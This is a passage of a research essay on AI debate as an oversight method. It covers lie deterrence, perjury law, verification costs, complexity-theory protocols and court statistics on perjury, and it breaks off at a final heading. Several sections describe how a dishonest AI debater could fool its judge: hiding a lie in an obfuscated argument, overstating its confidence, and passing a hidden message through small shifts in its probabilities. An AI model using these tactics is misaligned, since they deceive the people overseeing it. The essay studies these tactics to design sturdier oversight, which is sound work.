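| 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 3 |
| 8 | 92% | 6 |

If the judge disregards only the claims that the opponent refutes, a debater who tells four lies still benefits from three of them on average. Under the caught-lie rule, one exposed lie cancels the benefit of all the others. The rule therefore penalizes a debater who tells many lies much more than one who tells a single lie.

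If checking a false claim always exposes it and the earlier chances of winning still apply, the debater with the good case has a 60% chance of winning with one lie among 40 claims, compared with 50% if honest. Four lies reduce that chance to at most 30%, even if the debater would be certain to win when unexposed. The debater with the weak case has a 45% chance with one lie, compared with 10% if honest, and again at most 30% with four. Both debaters do best with one lie, so they have reason to choose it carefully.

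The 25% figure is an overestimate, because a careful liar would choose a lie like the one about the private conversation, where a check would find nothing. But if only ten of the 40 claims affect the result and the opponent can tell which, it can check all ten, including any lie that matters. The debater could respond by adding true but irrelevant claims that look important. If that brings the total to 100 and the opponent has to check at random, ten checks will reach a single lie only 10% of the time. The fixed limit on statements in the 2018 debate game restricts this padding.

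Long arguments also put honest debaters at risk of being punished for mistakes. If 2% of an honest debater's claims are mistaken, a judge who checks ten claims will find at least one error in about 18% of debates. A judge who treats every falsehood as a lie would punish honest debaters almost as often as debaters who tell one lie in 40 claims. Deterrence depends on the gap between those two rates, so very little of it would remain.

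### Bronston's answer and the literal-truth defence

The misleading but true answer in *Bronston v. United States* would have taken very little effort to refute. Samuel Bronston's film company had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. When a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss account himself, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." He had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn cheques on it for more than $180,000. The lawyer moved on and asked whether anyone held Swiss accounts on his behalf.

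A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction because it considered his half-truth a lie "by negative implication". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that the perjury statute covers what a witness "states", not what the statement implies. He also reasoned that it was the lawyer's job to get a direct answer. Bronston's failure to give one should have alerted the lawyer, who could have settled the matter with one more question.

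Burger was also concerned about honest witnesses. People under pressure often misunderstand questions or give answers that miss the point. If juries could convict them for what their answers seemed to imply, witnesses would not know how far they were responsible for a lawyer's poor questioning. According to a history of perjury law he cited, the main concern when the offence first developed was to avoid penalties so severe that they discouraged people from testifying. In the terms used earlier, he feared a high rate of punished errors, *e*.

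The trial judge had compared Bronston to a witness who enters a store 50 times but says "five times" when asked how often. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because "five times" answers the question and gives the lawyer no reason to suspect anything. The Court also doubted that the answer was even technically true.

Bronston's answer was easy to refute, but that did not help the creditors because their lawyer apparently failed to notice the evasion. Burger suggested a reason in a footnote. Listeners assume that an answer is relevant to the question, and an answer about the company is relevant only if it means that Bronston had no account of his own, so the lawyer may have inferred a denial that Bronston never made.

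Peter Tiersma, a law professor, objected in 1990 that perjury should depend on what a witness means to communicate. *Did Samuel Bronston Commit Perjury?* (López, 2021) sets out his argument that Bronston made a false statement if he intended his answer to convey that he had never had a personal account, or knew that the lawyer would take it that way. Tiersma also pointed to *People v. Meza*, a California case in which a prospective juror kept his hand down when a clerk asked those who knew the defendant to raise their hands. The defendant was his brother-in-law. The courts convicted the man of perjury, although he had said nothing that could be literally true or false.

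Tiersma answered the complaint that intended meaning is too vague a standard by saying that literal meaning is vague too. López thinks this counts against Tiersma, because a court would then have two sources of vagueness, and jurors would have to guess at intentions. López prefers to look at the structure of the conversation. A reply to a yes-or-no question contains an unspoken yes or no, and the listener fills in whichever makes sense. "Yes, the company had an account there" makes little sense as a reply to a question about Bronston himself, while "No, the company had an account there" makes sense. The unspoken word must therefore be "no", which was false. This test might suit the judge of an AI debate because it doesn't require deciding what the debater intended, but it applies only to answers, not to misleading statements that a debater volunteers.

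López also describes Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides's game-theoretic model of the exchange. The witness scores 1 if an evasive answer misleads the lawyer, −1 if the lawyer sees through it, and −2 for openly refusing to answer. Evasion therefore always scores better than refusal, and its expected score is positive when the lawyer sees through it less than half the time.

The Court's reasoning transfers only partly to debate. In another footnote, Burger explains why the law of fraud punishes people who deceive with literally true statements. A fraudster chooses and arranges those statements, whereas in court the lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness discloses. An AI debater making its own case chooses and arranges its statements as a fraudster does, so the argument for leniency applies only when the debater is answering an opponent's questions.

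### Vague wording

A further question does not always establish whether an answer was false. Tiersma (2004), in *Did Clinton Lie?*, examines President Bill Clinton's sworn denials of an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. Clinton said her statement denying a "sexual relationship" was absolutely true. He later admitted intimate contact but maintained that most Americans would understand the phrase to mean intercourse. In a survey of about 600 students, almost all said intercourse counted as having "had sex", but just over 40% said the same of oral contact. Tiersma concludes that Clinton meant to mislead, but that it is harder to call an answer false when speakers disagree so much about the key term.

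Lawyers for Paula Jones, who was suing Clinton for sexual harassment, had also given him a written definition of "sexual relations". He later defended his denial by reading the definition word by word. Tiersma argues that a written definition invites such literal reading, so greater precision gave Clinton another way to evade the question.

Clinton also used the method that had worked for Bronston, which was to imply an answer without stating it. When asked whether he had ever been alone with Lewinsky in the Oval Office, he recalled one or two occasions when she had brought him papers. They seem to have been alone there ten to fifteen times.

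The Congressional Research Service reports that federal appeals courts have often read *Bronston* narrowly, so that some ambiguity in a question does not prevent a conviction. Only a "fundamentally ambiguous" question does, and some courts have said it is impossible to define exactly where fundamental ambiguity begins. *The Whole Truth?* (López, 2023) discusses a 2019 proposal by the legal scholar Robbins to extend the perjury statute to misleading and incomplete testimony. This would cover answers like Bronston's, but it would also bring back the risk to honest witnesses that worried Burger.

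### Brandolini's saying and beliefs that survive correction

The idea that falsehoods take less effort to make than to refute is often called Brandolini's law. In January 2013, Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a blog post about the saying, Brandolini had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched a television debate between the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio. The saying became popular after someone posted a photograph of his 2014 conference presentation on Twitter.

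Brandolini was describing what he had observed, not what he had measured. His claim is wrong as a general rule, because an invented court case takes about as long to refute as to make up. It also understates the difficulty of refuting a false account of a private conversation, which may be impossible.

Bullshit also differs slightly from lying. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in using the word for speech meant to influence people without regard for whether it is true. It proposes an index of how indifferent a language model is to the truth, which separates mistakes that match the model's internal beliefs from claims made regardless of those beliefs. A debater that doesn't care whether a claim is true may not believe it is false, so it may not be lying, and the caught-lie rule, read literally, would not apply to it.

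The saying is about the effort it takes to refute a falsehood, but psychologists have also studied how much of the false belief remains afterward. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even when they remembered the correction. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation, such as arson.

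Corrections can still work. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found that people generally moved towards the facts rather than away from them.

The warehouse experiment suggests that a debater does better to say what did happen than merely to show that the opponent's account is false. It also points to an advantage of the caught-lie rule over leaving jurors free to decide, as courts do. A juror who accepts that a witness lied may still be influenced by the lie when reaching a verdict, whereas a judge who follows the rule must vote against the liar even if some of the false belief remains.

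### Whether language models cheapen lying more than checking

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring Brandolini's ratio. Seven language models wrote false or misleading news articles, and an AI agent with web search checked them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast.

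That range reflects the prices of the models more than the difficulty of checking. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article, while the cost of writing varied more than thirtyfold. The same agent did all the checking, and a cheaper one would have lowered every ratio. Some claims also remained unresolved because the agent could search only public information. Most importantly, the comparison covers only AI writers and AI checkers. Finding out whether language models have cut the cost of fabrication more than the cost of checking would also require knowing what both cost when people did them. An 18-cent check presumably costs far less than an hour of a professional fact-checker's time.

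Deterrence depends less on this ratio than on how the cost of a check compares with the value of winning. An opponent with a lot at stake can easily afford 18 cents, but if both sides have the same small budget, the opponent can check only about one article in twelve. Under the caught-lie rule, a debater whose twelve articles were all false would still lose the round after one check, while one false article among eleven true ones would usually go undetected.

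*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Language models have probably made these references much easier to produce. Software can now often detect them in seconds, but the tenfold rise suggests that easier checking does little unless journals and reviewers use it.

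In at least one task, checking takes less time than generating. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) proposes testing whether a text came from a particular model by regenerating parts of it. Generating 792 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 32 seconds, and verifying the last 50 took 2.6 seconds, which was 12.4 times faster. The method relies on random spot checks like those in the 40-claim example. It can show which model produced a text, but not whether the text is true.

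*Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates how hard a claim is to check from how often language models check it. The models looked for security flaws in computer code with the help of reports from another program, some of which were wrong. Three versions of DeepSeek compared false alarms with the code in about three quarters of their answers, but false assurances of safety in only about half. They missed more of the false assurances mainly because they didn't check them, though assurances may also be harder to refute, since that means establishing that a safeguard is missing rather than finding one that exists. When explicitly asked to check, a DeepSeek model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

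When asked for checks, the model also wrongly refuted 45% of true warnings, but only 2% of true assurances. If a judge relied on such a checker to enforce the caught-lie rule, a debater who reported a real flaw would lose the round almost half the time.

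## Mathematical results on when a lie can be refuted

Ten random checks among forty claims will usually miss a single lie. But in some arguments, an opponent who knows the truth can find one lie among a million statements in about 20 steps, because the liar must defend it in smaller and smaller pieces. Theorists of AI debate began with such arguments in 2018. Much of their later work deals with arguments where this method fails because the opponent cannot tell which piece is false.

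### Finding a lie by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrated the favourable case with prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes, so Alice must also give a count for each half of the range.

The true counts are 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 above it. Alice's two counts add up to a false total, so at least one of them must be false. She might give 41,538 and 36,961. Bob, who knows the true counts, points to the upper half, and Alice must then split that half in the same way. Twenty rounds reduce a million numbers to one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Alice is then making a false claim about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge can test it.

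If Alice's total is false, she can choose where to hide the lie but can't get rid of it. If her total is true, she can answer truthfully at every stage, and Bob has no winning challenge. The first three steps of exposure therefore work every time, with a 100% chance of exposure under the caught-lie rule, and no honest debater loses by mistake.

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result after a million steps and after half a million, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The simulation must have no randomness.

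### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues generalised the example using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

Such a judge, working alone, can settle the class of questions called P. If one debater may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle the class NP, which includes very large sudoku puzzles. Complexity theorists believe that a reply from a second debater extends the range further, and so does each reply after that. If the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long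 it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Under the theorem, every question in PSPACE has a suitable judge and a debate length for which best play by both sides leads to the right answer. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and it does not show how they would find their best play. A laptop can play Bob's part for primes below a million. For primes of up to 300 digits, halving would still take only about 1,000 rounds, but Bob would need counts that nobody could compute, since the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps. They call these theoretical results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

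### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Suppose Bob knows that Alice's total is false but cannot tell which half is wrong. He can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often create this situation deliberately, and called the result an obfuscated argument.

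Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. A dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime can pick some number X and argue that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number.

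The honest debater argues that the quick test is reliable and supports this with a proof. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains an error somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater alleges a flaw in the other's argument but can't locate it.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in the proof should be easy to find and factors are not, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They worried more about a general method that leaves no such obvious sign.

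A debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then arguing both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false because F is false. If A is false, logicians count "if A, then F" as true because its condition is not met. The debater can split each part again with a new statement, which produces four claims, only one of them false. After 20 rounds, there are about a million claims, and still only one is false.

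This debater is lying about the conclusion but has good reason to believe almost any individual step. An opponent who has to show the judge what is false therefore fails to expose the lie.

Penalties are of little use when a lie is very unlikely to be exposed. If the chance of exposure is one in a million, an outside penalty would have to be worth about 300,000 wins to deter even the debater with the good case from lying. Judges would also have to wrongly punish honest debaters less than once in a million rounds.

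### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while running debates between people. The debaters argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and colleagues say the target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

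As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to each physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half written out. The debaters' estimates of the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

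This evidence consists of examples the researchers built and examined themselves, rather than a measured success rate. According to a reply in the post's comments, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater could be vague or change the subject.

The difficulty probably extends beyond physics, because experts often know things they can't fully explain. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be right to trust one approach, but a layperson can't check that experience step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. In their complexity analogy, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what a judge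 can trust from PSPACE to MA. MA is roughly the class of questions whose answers have a reasonably short written proof that a judge can check using randomness.

### Questioning a saved copy

Ordinary evasion was easier to stop because the cross-examination rule lets a debater question copies of its opponent. The researchers save each copy when the opponent makes a statement, so the copy does not know what happens later in the debate. If the opponent said that the ice "displaces more water", its copy cannot choose whichever meaning later turns out to help.

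The rules allow questions and answers of up to 200 characters. The questioner can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so in some experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in the debater's place. American lawyers get some of the same benefit from depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial, though a witness can still adjust the rest of the story afterwards.

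To stop debaters from dodging questions, another rule narrowed each round to one claim and one objection. If a debater's statements were true but gave a false impression, the opponent could start a debate about whether they supported the answer.

A debater trained only to win would learn to exaggerate its confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a scoring rule that gives debaters the highest expected score for stating their real probabilities.

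When debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions with exponentially long proofs. It doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the copies of the debater that an opponent questions don't know where the flaw is either.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by making one debater write out the whole argument. The debate then has three stages:

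1. Alice writes down every step of the computation that leads to her answer.
2. Bob looks for a mistake and names its location.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Bob can find any mistake because he can repeat each step himself. If the argument has a million steps, he may need to make a million small checks, but the judge needs to make only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying. They prove that the honest side can always win in this setting with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

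The guarantee applies only to arguments that people could verify in full if they had enough time. An expert's intuition does not qualify unless the expert can break it down into steps that people could check. An AI system that wrote a large program would also have to explain why every part worked.

A second version allows for disagreement among human judges. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must predict what share of people would agree the flaw exists, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction.

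In this version the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The proof also requires a limit on how much small errors can add up. If changing every human judgement by one percentage point can change the final result by at most *K* points, the number of judgements needed grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the argument. For *K* = 1, the published formula still requires about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The researchers chose the formula to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

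*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Suppose one debater, Alice, gets her answer from a circuit with a million logic gates, each turning two bits into one. She writes down every gate's output, and the other debater, Bob, points to a wrong one. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, then three more for its output and two inputs.

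Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, for every problem debate can efficiently settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In their conclusion, they put this at about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. Their formula gives a somewhat higher but still small figure for harder problems, such as 43 bits if the judge's full check would take a trillion gates. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether it holds for limited ones. With limited computing power, Bob may be unable to find the wrong gate even though the judge could check it in seconds.

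### Putting a probability on each claim

The requirement to write everything out sacrifices much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal, in which debaters explore only a small part of a huge argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that advantage by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

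1. Alice gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice wins points from Bob if his estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses points to him if it is wrong in the other direction. The larger the error, the more points she wins or loses.

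Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the conclusion is false but each claim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a claim and says 90% is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both herself and Bob.

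Alice could benefit if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, without using vastly more computing power than Alice, can find estimates that she can't significantly improve on, averaged over many questions. But the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each stage. For ten claims this is about a billion, so the method is practical only if each stage has few claims.

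However, an honest Alice may also struggle. If all ten claims are true and Bob gives each a 90% probability, she gains only 0.1 by correcting one. With a hundred claims at 99%, she gains only 0.01. The theorem therefore requires a true argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing each claim with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*.

If a conclusion requires all ten claims in a set to be true, *ρ* is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, *ρ* is only 4, because at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. When *ρ* is small, if Bob is badly wrong about the conclusion, he must also be badly wrong about some of the claims, which gives an honest Alice something to correct.

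Over *d* levels of argument, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, so a training process might have to detect small differences in score. If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but some honest debaters will lose, which weakens their reason to be honest.

The first version of the proof also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected. The corrected version from July 2026 still gives a guarantee only on average, and Bob's best estimates may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way.

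### Random checks on robust arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) removes both of those limitations for the same class of problems and gives an explicit minimum for the chance of catching a false answer. Suppose Alice lists 66 of 99 published papers as supporting her conclusion, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the papers on her list then don't support it. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false claim.

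If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake could change the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 2%. The protocol lets Bob object that the result is too sensitive to a single mistake, and Alice then loses immediately, even if all 50 papers do support her. She has to find a less sensitive argument or give up the claim.

To choose what to check with the right probabilities, Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, not which of them are wrong. When an argument has *d* levels and its sensitivity at each level is at most *ρ*, one run of the debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. Repeating the debate raises the chance. Assuming *ρ* = 4 and 99 claims at each branching, the table shows how many runs would deter lying in the earlier examples, where deterrence required a 37.5% chance of exposure for the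 debater with the good case and 83% for the one with the weak case.

| Levels | Chance of exposure in one run | Runs to deter the good case | Runs to deter the weak case | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 | 7 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 8 | 28 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 30 | 114 | 970,299 |

With three levels, 114 human judgements can therefore deter a debater from hiding a lie among almost a million claims. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so it should be easier to reach through training.

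These figures assume the judge always judges a single claim correctly. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 114 runs about 68% of the time. A judge who treated any loss as proof of a lie would punish most honest debaters. The judge could require several losses instead, but would then need more runs.

The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only access human judgement by asking questions and seeing the answers. Finding the flaw takes a number of questions roughly proportional to *ρ*^*d*. For an argument that splits 20 times into two claims that must both be true, *ρ* is 2 and *ρ*^*d* is about a million, the same figure as in the obfuscated argument. New debate rules alone cannot fix this, so either Bob would need some other way of knowing where the flaw is, or the researchers would need to understand human judgement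 well enough to predict the answers.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They design proofs that a single AI system can give to a judge, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the number of judgements the judge has to check is some fixed multiple of 100, however many the full computation uses. This version also assumes that the system can't break certain cryptographic methods and that the computation is precisely described from the start. In such cases, the threat of random checks could deter a false answer without an opponent.

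### True statements that favour the wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a debate in which nobody lies. The debaters take turns revealing facts, and the judge can verify one fact at the end. The paper leaves out lies because a lie would not be worth telling if the opponent could point it out and the judge could test and penalise it. This assumes that the threat of exposure and a penalty deters all lying, yet the wrong answer can still win in three ways.

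The two sides may need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the question is whether all 40 bolts in a bridge are sound, and they are. If each side can make only ten statements, the honest debater can show that ten bolts are sound, and the opponent can talk about something else. A judge who thinks each of the other 30 bolts is as likely to be faulty as sound will put the chance that all 40 are sound at about one in a billion.

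A single unseen fact may also decide the result. If the question is whether the number of faulty bolts is odd or even, a judge who has seen 39 faulty bolts may still have no idea of the answer. With other starting beliefs, the judge could be very confident after every statement and still switch answers each time a new fault is revealed.

Debaters can also waste an opponent's turns with true but distracting facts. If one side mentions rust on a bolt, the other has to use a turn to show that the rust is only on the surface. A fact that takes several replies to explain uses up more turns. Brandolini's complaint that nonsense takes more effort to refute than to produce therefore has a counterpart in debates where every statement is true.

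In this model, the right answer wins if each debater can reveal every relevant fact, but the judge can end up as wrong as possible if each can reveal all but one. Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because the debaters can then present their strongest evidence first and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the speaking order. If the result changes much, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

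*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines what a debater can do unchallenged even when the verdict is right. In its example, two debaters argue about whether a bridge is safe. The debater who correctly says it is unsafe wins, but chooses evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge was not asked to decide who was at fault for the damage, so the opponent may have no reason to dispute the suggestion of neglect.

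The paper studies the problem in the 2023 protocol, where Alice reports a probability at each step. She can convey a hidden message by shifting each report slightly up or down. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and the verdict hardly changes. But over *T* steps with shifts of size *Δ*, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to *Δ*²*T* until she has conveyed the whole message.

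As a partial remedy, Bob can be allowed to challenge the average error over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps can detect a persistent shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a single-step check can detect. The judge has to do more work, and Alice can still use smaller shifts or vary them.

### Rival advocates in economic models

Economists studied similar questions long before AI debate. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), modelled advocates who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. A sceptical decision-maker may not need rival advocates to work out what an advocate is withholding. A buyer who knows that a seller could prove a car's low mileage can take silence about mileage as a sign that it is high. This inference works only if the buyer knows what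 the seller could have proved and what the seller wants.

Kovařík and Carey's judge lacks this scepticism and ignores why debaters choose their facts. A sceptical judge could easily settle the question about the bolts, because the debater who says the bridge has a faulty bolt would have shown it if there were one. But this reasoning fails if that debater can plausibly reply that a bolt is faulty and nobody knows which one. Honest debaters facing an obfuscated argument have to make the same kind of reply, that the argument has a flaw but nobody knows where.

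Milgrom and Roberts also considered decision-makers who take evidence at face value. Competition between advocates does not generally protect such decision-makers, but it can if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. For every wrong decision, someone must prefer the right one and be able to prove the facts that support it. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have opposed interests, so proof is usually the harder condition to meet, and ten statements about 40 bolts do not provide it.

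Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), showed that advocates with conflicting interests may need to prove much less than the whole truth. In their model, the advocates speak in turn and all know the facts, but can prove only some of them. Roughly, it can be enough that whenever one advocate makes a false claim, another has evidence ruling it out. If a man falsely claims he was in Leeds on Monday, a rival can refute him with a photograph of him in London that day, without proving what he was doing there. If he then falsely claims he was at a London hospital, someone needs evidence against that too.

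The manager's false denial of a private conversation fails even this weaker test because no evidence rules the denial out. When an argument is obfuscated, evidence against it exists, but the honest debater cannot find it. This difficulty cannot arise in Lipman and Seppi's model, where advocates always know what evidence they have.

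## Court records and surveys on how often sworn lies are caught

A mathematical model can show when an opponent could refute a lie, but not how often opponents do so in practice. Courts don't record that either, but they do record how many people are charged with perjury, and the number is very small.

### Perjury charges in the United States

Cooter and Emons cite 87 federal perjury cases among nearly 50,000 criminal cases in 1997, or about one in 575. For 1956 and 1957, they cite 161 perjury cases among 56,859, or one in 353. On these figures, the percentage fell by almost 40% over 40 years, though they write that it changed little.

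It has fallen much further since. U.S. Courts' long-run table, *U.S. District Courts—Criminal Defendants Filed, by Offense*, counts defendants instead of cases and classifies each by the major offence charged.

| Year to September | Perjury defendants | All criminal defendants | Perjury defendants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 110 | 63,986 | 1 in 580 |
| 2005 | 73 | 91,632 | 1 in 1,260 |
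| 2010 | 34 | 99,939 | 1 in 2,940 |
| 2015 | 23 | 79,834 | 1 in 3,470 |
| 2020 | 19 | 73,740 | 1 in 3,880 |
| 2025 | 10 | 79,029 | 1 in 7,900 |

The courts revised their classification in 2005, so the 1995 figure may not be fully comparable with the later ones. A rise in immigration defendants from 4,472 to 32,393 also reduced perjury's share of the total, but the number of perjury defendants itself fell by 91%. The 2025 figure was not an outlier, since U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Commenced (Excluding Transfers), by Offense* lists between 8 and 16 perjury defendants in each of the previous four years. Someone charged with both a large fraud and perjury may appear only under fraud, so the true number of people facing a perjury charge is probably somewhat higher.

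The total number of defendants is a poor denominator because most never had a trial. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense*, federal courts closed the cases of 82,042 defendants in the year to September 2025, and only 1,555 of them had a trial that reached a verdict. Ten perjury defendants is about one for every 156 defendants tried to a verdict.

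This isn't a true rate either, since witnesses also testify before grand juries, at pretrial hearings and in civil suits. The right denominator would be the number of lies told under oath, which nobody knows. Cooter and Emons report that a search of computer records found only 25 federal prosecutions for perjury in civil cases in 1998. The federal figures also leave out the state courts, which hold most American criminal trials.

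### Perjury charges in Britain

Courts in England and Wales sentenced four adults for perjury in 2019 and three in 2020, according to the Sentencing Council's *Perverting the Course of Justice and Witness Intimidation Annex A*. The pandemic disrupted courts in 2020, but the numbers were already low. The total from 2010 to 2020 was 70, and the highest annual figure was 15, in 2015.

The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics, 2019* reports that 1.37 million defendants were prosecuted in magistrates' courts that year, or roughly 340,000 for every perjury sentence. Many of these prosecutions were for minor offences where hardly anyone testifies. Some people who lie to a court may instead be charged with perverting the course of justice, a broader offence for which courts sentenced 576 adults in 2019.

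The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, left perjury out of a set it proposed in 2022 because there were so few cases. The New Law Journal's *Witness intimidation guidelines issued* (2022) reports that five people were sentenced for perjury in 2020, rather than three.

Older official figures are far higher. Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, lists 149 prosecutions and 135 convictions in 1979, and 232 prosecutions and 193 convictions in 1995. Hansard (1999) lists 238 prosecutions and 173 convictions for 1997. But the 1979–1995 series also counts false statements under several other laws, so comparing 193 convictions with four sentences would greatly exaggerate the fall.

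*Perjury and false statements*, a study in the *Criminal Law Review*, followed people convicted between 1979 and 2001 and reported a decline in both recorded offences and convictions. This conflicts with the rise reported in Hansard up to 1995, perhaps because the study used a different definition or because convictions fell after that year. Only about one in forty of the offenders was later convicted of perjury again, but prosecutions are so rare that this figure is a poor guide to how many of them lied under oath again.

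Counts for particular courts are just as small. The Ministry of Justice's *Family Courts* (2017) reports 16 prosecutions for perjury in the family courts of England and Wales in 2016, which officials had to find by searching case files by hand. In Scotland, prosecutors brought perjury as the main charge against eight people in the five years to 2019–20, and courts convicted six of them, according to the Scottish Government's *Statistics for perjury charges*.

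### Why prosecutors charge so few witnesses

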